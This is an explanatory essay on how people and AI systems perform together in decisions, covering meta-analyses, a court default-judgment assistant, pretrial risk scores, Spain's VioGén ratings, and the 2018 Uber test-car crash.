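The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the groups, N is the total number of participants in them, and the part in square brackets corrects for small samples. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 in a large experiment means the pairs scored about 2.3 points lower than the comparison.

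The pairs did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. But compared with whichever partner did better alone, they did worse:

| Experiments | g against the better partner | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
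| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The better partner's performance is a demanding standard for the pair, because a researcher can identify that partner after testing both, while an employer has to choose beforehand. The result for creating content is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although it differed significantly from the result for choosing between options. Whether the AI gave an explanation or showed its confidence made no significant difference.

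To illustrate why it matters who is better alone, Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If people and the AI made errors independently, exactly one of them would be right on about 48% of the hotel reviews and 36% of the bird images. To score 69% overall, people judging the hotel reviews would have had to choose correctly between their own answer and the AI's in about 60% of those cases. Always choosing the AI's answer would have been right in 69% of them. People identifying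 birds would have had to choose correctly in about 86% of such cases, when always keeping their own answer would have been right in only 61%.

The hotel result also shows that under-reliance hurt the pairs more than over-reliance did. A person who accepted every suggestion would score exactly as well as the AI, so over-reliance can stop a pair from improving on the AI but cannot make it do worse. A pair scores lower only if the person rejects right suggestions more often than they correct wrong ones. The same is true whenever people make the final decision, as they did in over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, so the −0.54 in the table is evidence that under-reliance is common and harmful.

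People may also undervalue a good AI before they start using it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, that chance was worth about 45, 35 and 25 cents, so people who had seen the best tool underbid the most. Some caution was reasonable, because participants had to write the instructions and might write bad ones. But the bids fell by only 6 cents while the estimated value fell by 20, so people seem to have responded less to the tool's quality than they should have.

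Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new one, in *AutoAnalysis*, that covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. AI agents search for papers, decide which to include and extract the results, repeating the process as new studies appear. The October version has 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

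Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second result comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. Its confidence interval overlaps the earlier result's, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that pairs have got worse.

This time, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone, but they may not have helped people recognise errors. If the AI is the stronger partner, as it typically was on decision tasks, an explanation that makes people accept more of its answers, right or wrong, will also improve their results. Bansal and colleagues found this flaw in the early tests. The comparison is also exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

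The automated method adds some uncertainty. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves and used a second AI agent for larger checks, but they acknowledge that the two agents could make similar errors. Still, the new analysis found the same pattern as the 2024 one, in which people chose which papers to include.

### Whether to remove the human

The meta-analyses support an argument for removing the person when an AI makes better decisions alone than with someone who can overrule it. Decisions would be more accurate, faster and cheaper. In every early experiment on explanations for which Bansal and colleagues had full figures, the AI alone would have done better than the pair. The argument applies only to tasks where the AI outperforms the person, but there will be more of these as AI improves.

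An organisation can have people review only some cases and let the AI decide the rest, as the Swedish screening programme did when it assigned a second radiologist only to high-scoring mammograms. In the new meta-analysis, human–AI pairs that divided the work in some way tended to do better.

It is hard to know which cases to give to people. Xu and colleagues tested several rules for choosing between a model's answer and people's answer, based on how confident each was, on 952 questions about general knowledge, long texts, deception and other subjects. GPT-5-mini alone got 68.9% right, and a majority vote of people got 49.9%. The best rule got 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points that could easily be chance.

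People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers could not have reached 78%. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were, and in detecting deception it was no better than chance. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have corrected more of the model's errors.

One reply to the argument for removing people is that the experiments don't resemble real work. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the tasks researchers choose may not be representative. In a 2026 review of recent studies, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues argue that the field largely neglects realistic decisions. A typical participant spends a few minutes on an unfamiliar task and has only the information given to the AI, while a claims reviewer may have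 years of experience and can phone the plumber for more information. But real working conditions don't always favour people, because reviewers may also be tired, rushed or bored.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic task, and the human–AI pair did better. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the other side a default judgment. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for these in debt cases, and its lawyers spend about four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen requirements. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

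The researchers worked with the court's judges and lawyers to design an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that recommends whether a case meets each requirement. The model first extracts relevant quotes and tables from the case file, and the software discards any that it can't find in the original documents. The model then writes its recommendation with links to the remaining evidence. The reviewer can therefore check that evidence as well as the model's stated reasons, which don't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer.

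Sixty-six law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. They had up to ten minutes per case. On the average requirement, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time.

The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements tested. Pairs usually do worse than the AI alone when the AI is more accurate than the person, but here the pairs beat the assistant on six of the seven requirements, by one to three percentage points. These differences were not statistically significant, so they don't establish that the pairs were better, but there was no sign of the usual loss. Students working with the assistant caught most of its errors, though they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

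The assistant's quotes may explain the difference. Case files averaged 55 pages, so a student could check a quoted payment date much faster than find it. The gains were generally largest where reviewers had to search several pages for a fact, as Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict. However, no group saw the recommendations without the quotes, so the experiment didn't isolate their effect. The students also had more than twice as long per case as the court's own lawyers, who might have less time to check the evidence.

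Another reply is that accuracy counts all errors equally, although some do much more damage than others. One requirement in the default-judgment experiment was that the company must not ask for more than it had originally claimed. Students working alone got 90% of these decisions right, and students with the assistant got 91% right. But students with the assistant caught 94% of the excessive requests, compared with 61% for students working alone, while wrongly rejecting slightly more of the valid ones. There were only 18 excessive requests, so the percentages caught are imprecise. Even so, a debtor who would otherwise have to pay too much would care more about the increase in excessive requests caught than about the increase in valid requests rejected.

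The assistant alone was right on 93% of these decisions, so a court that looked only at accuracy would prefer it to the pair. A court that cared more about protecting debtors would need to know how many excessive requests the assistant and the pair would each miss. Even if missing an excessive request is worse than wrongly flagging an acceptable one, that is not in itself a reason to keep a person, because a designer can also build this difference into the software, for example by making it flag a request whenever there is any doubt.

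Whether or not software makes fewer errors, a person who loses a court case or a benefit may have a right to be heard by someone who can consider an unexpected argument, give reasons and answer for the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. Where they do, the useful comparison is between a person with the AI and a person without it, and on average the person with the AI does considerably better.

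This is a good reason to keep a person only if that person really makes the decision. The price-classification experiment by Matschak and colleagues suggests that explanations can weaken reviewers' sense of responsibility, even though reviewers may need explanations to question the software's advice. Human review in court can also give defendants little protection. Worledge and colleagues found defects that should have prevented judgment in six of 92 requests that the Los Angeles court had reviewed without the assistant, and the court had rejected none of the six on those grounds.

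## Judges and police officers given risk scores

The students who reviewed default judgments could compare the assistant's quotes with the case file. A judge at a bail hearing can't make a similar check, because the judge must predict what a person will do over the coming months. Police officers who assess the danger to a victim of domestic violence have the same difficulty. Both now use risk scores from software. American judges often override the scores, while Spanish police reportedly accept them about 95% of the time.

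### How a pretrial score reaches the judge

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home before the trial and on what terms. One widely used aid is the Public Safety Assessment. In Dane County, Wisconsin, it uses the person's age, current charge and criminal record, but not their race or sex, and it requires no interview (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, 2020). The record includes earlier convictions, missed court dates, and jail or prison sentences (APPR, *The Public Safety Assessment*, 2021).

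A formula gives these factors whole-number weights and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also produces a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second formula combines the scores with local policy, state law and the county's resources to produce a recommendation. The main choice in Dane County is between cash bail, which the person must deposit before going home, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

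A court official called a commissioner makes the decision. The commissioner receives the scores and the recommendation on a paper printout and is free to ignore both. A high score means that people with similar records have committed crimes more often, not that this person will commit one. A commissioner who releases someone with a high score and never sees them again may have judged well or been lucky.

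### The randomised trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and the county gave the commissioner the printout in only half of the hearings, chosen at random. The latest analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases in the trial.

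| Recommendation and decision | Printout withheld | Printout provided |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond given | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail set | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Commissioners who saw the printout agreed with its recommendation in about three cases out of four, but they would have agreed in about seven out of ten without seeing it, so the printout raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Commissioners who saw it still gave a signature bond to 48% of the people for whom it recommended cash bail.

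To find out whether the printout improved decisions, the researchers had to overcome what statisticians call the selective labels problem. If a commissioner sets cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond, so the researchers can't count how often cash bail was unnecessary. But they can work out whether the printout made unnecessary cash bail more or less common, because random assignment gives both groups about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble.

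Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom an unknown number, H, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Commissioners give signature bonds to 560 of those H people without the printout and to 575 with it. The number of unnecessary bail decisions is H − 560 without the printout and H − 575 with it, a reduction of 15 whatever H is. If five more people with signature bonds commit new crimes in the group with the printout, the total number of errors falls by ten.

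In the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors of either kind. They estimated that the best rule would be to provide the printout only for people with fairly high scores and the violence flag, but even that would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a similar experiment in which software advised online workers only when it was predicted to be more accurate than they were.

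The recommendation alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' own decisions. The article's abstract describes the recommendation as performing worse overall, but for new crimes, the commissioners were clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail decision counts at least 1.78 times as much as a signature bond followed by a new crime. If the two errors count equally, the result is inconclusive. The evidence for the commissioners is stronger for violent crime, where Ben-Michael and colleagues put the threshold at 0.35 in their 2024 preprint. The researchers also generated decisions from the same information with Llama 3, a language model, and these too were harsher than the commissioners'.

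Some of this harshness came from the county's settings. In the group without the printout, the formula recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while commissioners imposed it on 25%. A county could relax its formula without changing the risk scores. However, better settings might not have helped much. The summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found that people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores.

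The final report also found larger changes in some decisions. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% when the commissioner did not. Yet 28% of people in the printout group and 27% in the other group committed new crimes, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial also found no significant effect on missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

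Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores may have separated people poorly by risk, and bail may have deterred very few of them. They estimate that only about 5% of people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. The 2025 article counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime on a signature bond, but if bail rarely deters people, many of these "correct" decisions prevented no crime.

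The same commissioners handled both groups of cases, so they may also have learned from the printouts to judge other cases similarly, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design trials for effects that change as people gain experience with software. But the Wisconsin result is not unusual. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

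### Uneven overrides in Kentucky and Virginia

Judges who rarely follow a score may still follow it more for some defendants than for others. Kentucky courts had used risk scores for decades when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants who scored below a cut-off. The economist Alex Albright compared decisions before and after the change, and for defendants on either side of the cut-off, to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score.

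The recommendations increased the use of bail without money by 50%, according to Albright. Judges departed from them more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score, so the same recommendation benefited Black defendants less. This difference doesn't by itself prove prejudice, because a judge may know things about a case that the score leaves out.

A 2018 brief by Stevenson and Doleac for the American Constitution Society reports a smaller change after the same reform. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. These figures are compatible with Albright's because they measure different things. A defendant who would have paid money bail is released either way, so removing the requirement to pay doesn't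 increase the number released.

In Virginia, judges use risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examined the effect of introducing these scores. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores, but the paper found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. The version published in 2024 again found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

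They also found that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that judges had aims other than preventing crime. For example, a judge may accept that a young defendant is likely to reoffend and still give a shorter sentence, because the judge considers young people less to blame. A researcher who counts only later crimes will record that decision as a mistake. The wrong-override rate, f, has a clear meaning only when the person has the same goal the software was designed to serve.

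### Advice that fits a stereotype

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied the uneven use of risk scores in experiments with members of the public recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. According to *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), participants with a risk assessment tool were more likely to predict a high risk of reoffending for Black defendants. The paper also notes that Dressel and Farid, who compared people's predictions with an algorithm's, did not find that race influenced people's judgements. Online workers lack a judge's training and responsibility, so these results are weak evidence about courtrooms. They do suggest that researchers should test how people use a score as well as whether the score is biased.

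Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested two explanations for how officials use such advice, automation bias and selective adherence. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and disregarding it when it doesn't. VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?* summarises their three experiments.

In the first experiment, members of the public saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. Participants who believed the prediction came from an algorithm did not defer to it more than those who believed it came from a human expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction made no significant difference.

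The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. It again found no automation bias, but unlike the second experiment, it found no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the participants were also different, so the experiment can't show whether the timing or the change in participants mattered. The selective adherence in the second experiment may also have been partly chance.

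Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's finding on automation bias covers only whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, a comparison Skitka did not make. People who followed bad advice from both equally often would show no automation bias on this measure.

Judges in Kentucky followed lenient recommendations less often for Black defendants, which resembles selective adherence. But Albright's data come from real cases, in which defendants with the same score can differ in other ways, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc could change a teacher's background and keep everything else the same.

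### Spanish police and VioGén

Spain's interior ministry has used the VioGén system since 2007 to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. A police officer asks the victim questions and enters her answers, and the software rates the risk on a scale up to "extreme". The rating largely determines the protection she gets. Officers occasionally and discreetly check on women with the lowest ratings, while women with the highest receive an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

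Officers can raise the rating by hand if they think the danger is greater. According to AlgorithmWatch, a 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases. Spanish officials gave The New York Times the same figure a decade later, for an investigation that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The officials may have measured it again or repeated the old result.

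The investigation also reported that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk had reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women after VioGén had assessed them. A judicial review examined 98 of these killings, and the software had rated 55 of those women at negligible or low risk.

These deaths are a serious warning, but judging how well the software distinguishes high risk from low also requires knowing how many women get each rating. If women rated negligible or low made up 80% of all the women but 56% of those killed, a woman with a higher rating would have been about three times as likely to be killed. If they made up only 40% of all the women, they would have been in more danger than the rest. The selective labels problem complicates the comparison further, because police protection may have saved women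 whom the software had correctly given high ratings.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to investigate VioGén. Eticas (2024), a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, offered to examine the system from the inside, but this never happened. In 2021, it began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with survivors of domestic violence. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has run VioGén since its early stages, told AlgorithmWatch that the system uses a "simple algorithm" but declined to disclose the exact formula.

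The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025, after officials faced questions about the system's effectiveness. The new version is known as VioGén 2. Spain in English's *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025) also linked the change to scrutiny of how heavily police relied on the ratings. A better formula could reduce wrong ratings, but it would not make officers better at catching those that remain.

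Women have continued to die after assessments. Lina Guillen went to the police in January 2025 because she feared for her life, and officers entered her case into VioGén. She was killed later that year, allegedly by her former partner (Diss and Wilson, 2025, *Spain uses an algorithm to rank how safe women are*). A single death cannot show whether the overhaul reduced the danger to women overall.

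### Why judges override and officers accept

Time pressure may encourage officers and judges to rely on risk scores, since accepting a rating takes less time than reconsidering it. But it can't explain the whole difference between the two countries, because American judges are rushed too. Bail hearings often last less than five minutes, according to techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), a report on Esthappan's research into how judges use the scores. Some judges said that they used the scores for efficiency.

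The official's role may matter more. A commissioner has to choose a type of bail in every case, and the printout is one more piece of information, whereas the VioGén rating stands unless an officer changes it, and a higher rating commits the police to more protection. If officers have to explain to a superior why they changed a rating but not why they kept it, they have a reason to accept it even when they have doubts. Judges are also used to deciding on their own authority.

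Then there is blame. If a judge releases someone who goes on to kill, everyone can see the mistake. If a judge sets unnecessary bail, nobody can know that the person would have behaved well. In a simple version of Albright's argument, a judge sets money bail when

p × C > D

where p is the judge's estimate of the chance of misconduct, C is the cost of a visible mistake and D is the cost of setting bail. Suppose p is 0.2, C is 10 and D is 1.5. Then p × C is 2, and the judge sets bail. If an official recommendation for leniency gives the judge cover and lowers C to 6, p × C falls to 1.2, and the judge doesn't set bail, although the estimate of risk is the same.

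Kentucky's reform made it possible to test this because judges already had risk scores when the state added recommendations. If the recommendations could only change judges' predictions, they should have had no effect. They did have an effect, which supports Albright's view that a mistake has milder consequences for a judge who followed a recommendation. Judges may also have taken the recommendations as a sign of what the state wanted, which would have a similar effect even if they were not worried about blame.

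Esthappan also found that judges often deferred to the scores when they thought a charge had more to do with poverty or addiction than with public safety, because they saw little risk to their reputations if they were wrong. The score may protect a Spanish officer from blame in graver cases as well, because an officer who accepts a low rating can point to the software if the woman is attacked, while one who changes a rating is personally responsible for the new one.

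Fear of blame explains the decisions in Dane County less well. When commissioners had the printout, they gave a signature bond 162 times when it recommended cash bail, and set cash bail only 70 times when it recommended a signature bond. If they had mainly wanted to avoid blame, they would have had good reason to follow its recommendations of cash bail. They may have disagreed with the county's formula about how much risk justifies bail.

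No study has compared these explanations by putting judges and police officers in the same conditions. The two systems also count overrides differently. An officer worried about a woman could answer the questionnaire in a way that raises her rating, and the record would show that the officer accepted the rating even though the officer had influenced it.

### What an override rate can show

Even an accurate override rate reveals little on its own. In the terms of the joint error formula, the share of outputs that a reviewer changes is

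e × (1 − m) + (1 − e) × f

The first part covers wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the second covers right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Very different values of e, m and f can give the same total. Here are three invented police forces, each of which rates 1,000 cases and changes 50 of the ratings:

| Police force | Wrong ratings from the software | Wrong ratings corrected | Right ratings spoiled | Errors after review |
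|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 250 | 45 | 5 | 210 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 48 | 56 |

Officers in all three forces accept 95% of the ratings. Force A has good software and careful officers. Force B's officers rely too much on their software and accept most of its many errors. Force C has excellent software and would do better if its officers accepted every rating. A minister who knew only the 95% figure could not tell which force needed better software, better reviewers or no review.

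A high override rate also does not prove that officials rely too little on the recommendations. The commissioners in Dane County rejected about a quarter of the recommendations they saw, but following them more often would not necessarily have improved their decisions. Following every recommendation would have caused more unnecessary bail.

The trial also shows that researchers can separate deference from ordinary agreement by withholding the output at random. Spain could do something similar by having officers record their own rating before seeing the software's in a random sample of cases. Each woman could receive the higher of the two levels of protection, so the test would not deprive anyone of protection. If the officers' initial ratings matched the software's 93% of the time, little of the 95% agreement would be deference. If they matched 60% of the time, officers would be dropping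 most of their disagreements once they saw the software's rating. To find out whether that made women less safe, researchers would still need to know which rating was right when the two differed. This would be hard to determine in some cases because protection can prevent the violence that a higher rating predicted.

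## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. Neither the software driving the car nor the woman supervising it reacted in time to avoid her. A person supervising a self-driving car may have two or three seconds to react, while a commissioner in Dane County has a few minutes to decide whether to disagree with a printout, and a Spanish police officer can raise a rating before anyone acts on it.

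The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own experimental driving system. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

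### The last six seconds

At 9:58 in the evening, the road was dry and the streetlights were on. The car was travelling at about 44 mph on a test route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. Its software used radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect objects, and classified each one as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other".

The software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for that kind of object. A vehicle's goal, for example, was to keep driving along its lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.

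| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
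| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to use her movement, it assumed she had the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, as if she would stay where she was. Three-tenths of a second later, she was in the way and the plan no longer worked.

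The software never classified the victim as a pedestrian, and it might not have predicted that she would cross even if it had. It assigned no goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, so it could predict that they would cross only if it classified them consistently and tracked their movement. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely.

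Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for jaywalking. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

### A second without braking

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake, because Uber had programmed it to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision would require very hard or sudden braking. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and the delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

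When the one-second delay ended, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Uber limited the car's braking to 7 metres per second squared and did not let it increase by more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. If it had started braking at once within those limits, it would have hit her at roughly 35 mph. After the crash, Uber let the braking increase four times as fast, which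 would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. That might have made her injuries less severe, but the software had lost far more time in the four seconds when it mispredicted her path.

The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had set both to switch off whenever its own system was driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its systems switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But the NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain, in which the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting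 it.

Uber had real technical reasons for switching off Volvo's systems, but it solved both problems after the crash. It changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command should take priority.

### Where the operator was looking

A camera facing the driver's seat recorded Vasquez throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final look began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

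Vasquez's account with a video service was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The law firm Jones Day (2019), citing the police report, identifies the show as *The Voice*. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the driving system, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the crash site. According to the NTSB, a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. That limit may be too strict, because it appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time available, although a braking car covers less ground each second. Calculated from the distance, a driver would have had about 2.6 seconds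 to start braking fully.

Even an attentive operator would have had to decide whether to intervene. Uber expected operators to do so only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. An operator can't tell from the driver's seat whether the car is about to brake, and waiting to find out uses up the time needed to stop.

### Drivers who looked and did not act

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether drivers who are watching the road will intervene. On a Swedish test track, 76 people supervised a car that steered itself and followed another car for half an hour without trouble. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary object, either a bag of rubbish or an inflatable car. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it.

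*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis, describes the experiment in more detail. The test car was also a Volvo XC90, and its top speed of about 43 mph was almost the same as the Uber car's. A human driver hidden in the back seat played the part of the automation. Participants could see the object briefly from a distance, then again for about the last three seconds. The car neither braked nor warned them. The participants had been told beforehand that the car might not react to objects in the lane and that they had to intervene.

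The researchers also reminded participants to look ahead if they looked away too long or too often. They required 30 participants to keep their hands on the wheel, but this made no difference to how they responded. Some drivers hit the object without touching the wheel. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, and 77% said they had not realised they needed to intervene or had realised it too late.

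Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed, but Pipkorn and colleagues measured trust after the event. Someone who has just hit an object may explain it by saying they trusted the car. Since all 76 drivers used the automation, their crash rate does not show how many would have hit the object without it. The experiment shows that a driver can look at an obstacle, know the rules and still wait for the car to deal with it.

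In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) report an experiment in which people's reactions to a steering failure depended on how severe the failure was and how mentally busy they were. Their statistical model based on these reactions predicts that plausible failures would often lead to unsafe outcomes.

An attentive operator in Tempe might therefore have hit Herzberg too. We can't estimate how likely this was from the Volvo figure of 28%, because a person crossing a road differs from a rubbish bag behind another car, and Uber's operators had practised with moving dummies. Vasquez could not have made the Volvo drivers' mistake, because she was not looking.

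### One operator, few checks and no safety plan

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed five contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks;
- its ineffective oversight of operators;
- its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency;
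- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs;
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

It attributed the first three to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared attitudes and habits that govern how an organisation handles risk. The list leaves out a smaller condition at the site, a brick path on the central reservation that seemed to encourage people to walk there despite signs prohibiting crossing. The city replaced the path with rocks after the crash.

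Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to simplify the recording. This let the company run more cars. Other companies were more cautious. Fortune (2019) reported, for example, that General Motors' Cruise used two people.

The NTSB treated the second operator as a lost layer of protection. But in Skitka's flight simulator, pairs missed about as many problems as people working alone, so a second operator might have added less protection than the NTSB assumed. A colleague might still have helped in Tempe, because few people would watch television at work beside someone who could report them.

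Uber could also have discovered the problem from its own recordings. Its managers said they checked the footage of operators infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The company therefore knew that some operators used phones while driving, but not how many. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

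The group testing the cars had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. After the crash, Uber created a safety department and went back to two operators per car. It also installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. Such a system would probably have sounded when Vasquez looked away for 26.5 seconds, more than 20 minutes before the crash.

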